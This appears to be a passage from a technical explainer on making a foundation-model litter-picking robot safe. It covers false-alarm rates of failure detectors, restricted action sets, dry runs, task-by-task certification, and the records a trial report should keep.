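share of alarms that are real = *p* × *d* / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Here *p* is the share of attempts that fail, *d* the share of failures that the detector catches, and *f* the share of successes that trigger an alarm. Suppose the litter robot fails at 1 in 20 pickups, and the detector catches 80 per cent of failures and gives false alarms on 10 per cent of successes. In 1,000 pickups it catches 40 failures, misses 10 and raises 95 false alarms, so only about 30 per cent of its alarms are real. As the robot fails less often, that share falls, and the operator has more reason to ignore the alarm.

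In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) describe a failure detector that needs no examples of failure. It raises an alarm if the model's internal signals differ too much from those in its training data, or if its successive plans keep contradicting each other. They tested it on six real tasks, with about 80 runs per model. On a measure that combines false alarms and missed failures, where 1 is perfect, it scored 1.00 for one model on a kitchen task and 0.63 for another on a task with cups. This method would be easier for the litter team to adopt because a new robot has few recorded failures. But an unfamiliar scene does not always lead to failure, as Seligmann and colleagues note, so the detector could raise false alarms when rain changes how a field looks.

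Both detectors predict whether the robot will fail at its task, not whether it will cause harm. If the litter robot mistakes a phone for rubbish and bags it, the arm has succeeded at the task it was given, so there may be no failure to detect.

### Fewer actions, dry runs and certification by task

The team can also limit which actions the planning model can call. Hansen and Xu connected their planning model to Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, through a fixed set of functions for navigation and arm movement, and the robot fetched a snack on request. The litter robot might have four functions: walk to a point, look, pick up an object lighter than half a kilogram, and put it in the tray. The model could not then call for pushing, throwing or opening things, although a badly executed pickup could still push something over. A short list makes the hazard analysis manageable, but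 the robot could still pick up a phone instead of a can.

Before the robot picks anything up, the team can have the models propose actions without carrying them out. A person drives the robot around the field with its arm folded while the planning model names each object it would take. In a related test, Hansen and Xu evaluated their planner with a person controlling the robot remotely. If reviewers find no harmful choice in 600 independent proposals, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one in 200. At 200 items a day, the robot could still make one harmful choice a day, so the team should keep the tray. A dry run also cannot show how the model reacts to its own mistakes, such as a bag that tears as the arm lifts it.

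The Department of Defense recommends certifying autonomous systems task by task. The litter robot could first earn approval to walk across the empty field with its arm folded, then to pick up cans from short grass, and later to collect wrappers from under a hedge. It would need separate approval to work while walkers use the footpath. Each approval needs realistic scenarios and measures of accuracy, time and safety. The department acknowledges that these are slow to develop and that some scoring is subjective.

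Two tasks that are safe on their own can cause harm when done in sequence. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tests, the robot moves a hot pan onto a board, and the person then asks for the pan. The litter robot might put broken glass in a thin bag and later pass the bag to a volunteer. The team should therefore test likely sequences as well as individual tasks. Each approval should also name the model version it covers.

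### What the trial report should add

The Department of Defense uses the term "cognitive instrumentation" for recording how an autonomous system reaches its decisions. A trial report on a foundation-model robot needs to include the following in addition to the usual sensor logs and operating hours.

| Record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Exact version of every model, and the date and time of use | Shows which earlier results still apply |
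| Full prompt, including standing safety rules and the operator's words | Shows whether a different instruction caused the behaviour |
| Images that the models received, with times | Lets engineers give the same scene to another version |
| Every proposed action, including those that a person or program blocked | Shows how often other safeguards prevented harm |
| Permitted functions, limits and alarm thresholds | Shows what the models could have done, and whether anything changed |
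| Scores from detectors and reviewers, with the eventual outcome | Gives the rates of false alarms and missed failures |
| Delay between each image and the resulting movement | Shows how old the model's information was when the robot moved |

The team should log blocked proposals even though nothing happened. If a robot proposes ten times to pick up a phone and an operator refuses each time, its accident record is as clean as that of a robot that never proposes it. The team should also keep images from uneventful days to test the next model version. Those images will show people on the footpath, so the team has to decide beforehand who may see them and when to delete them.
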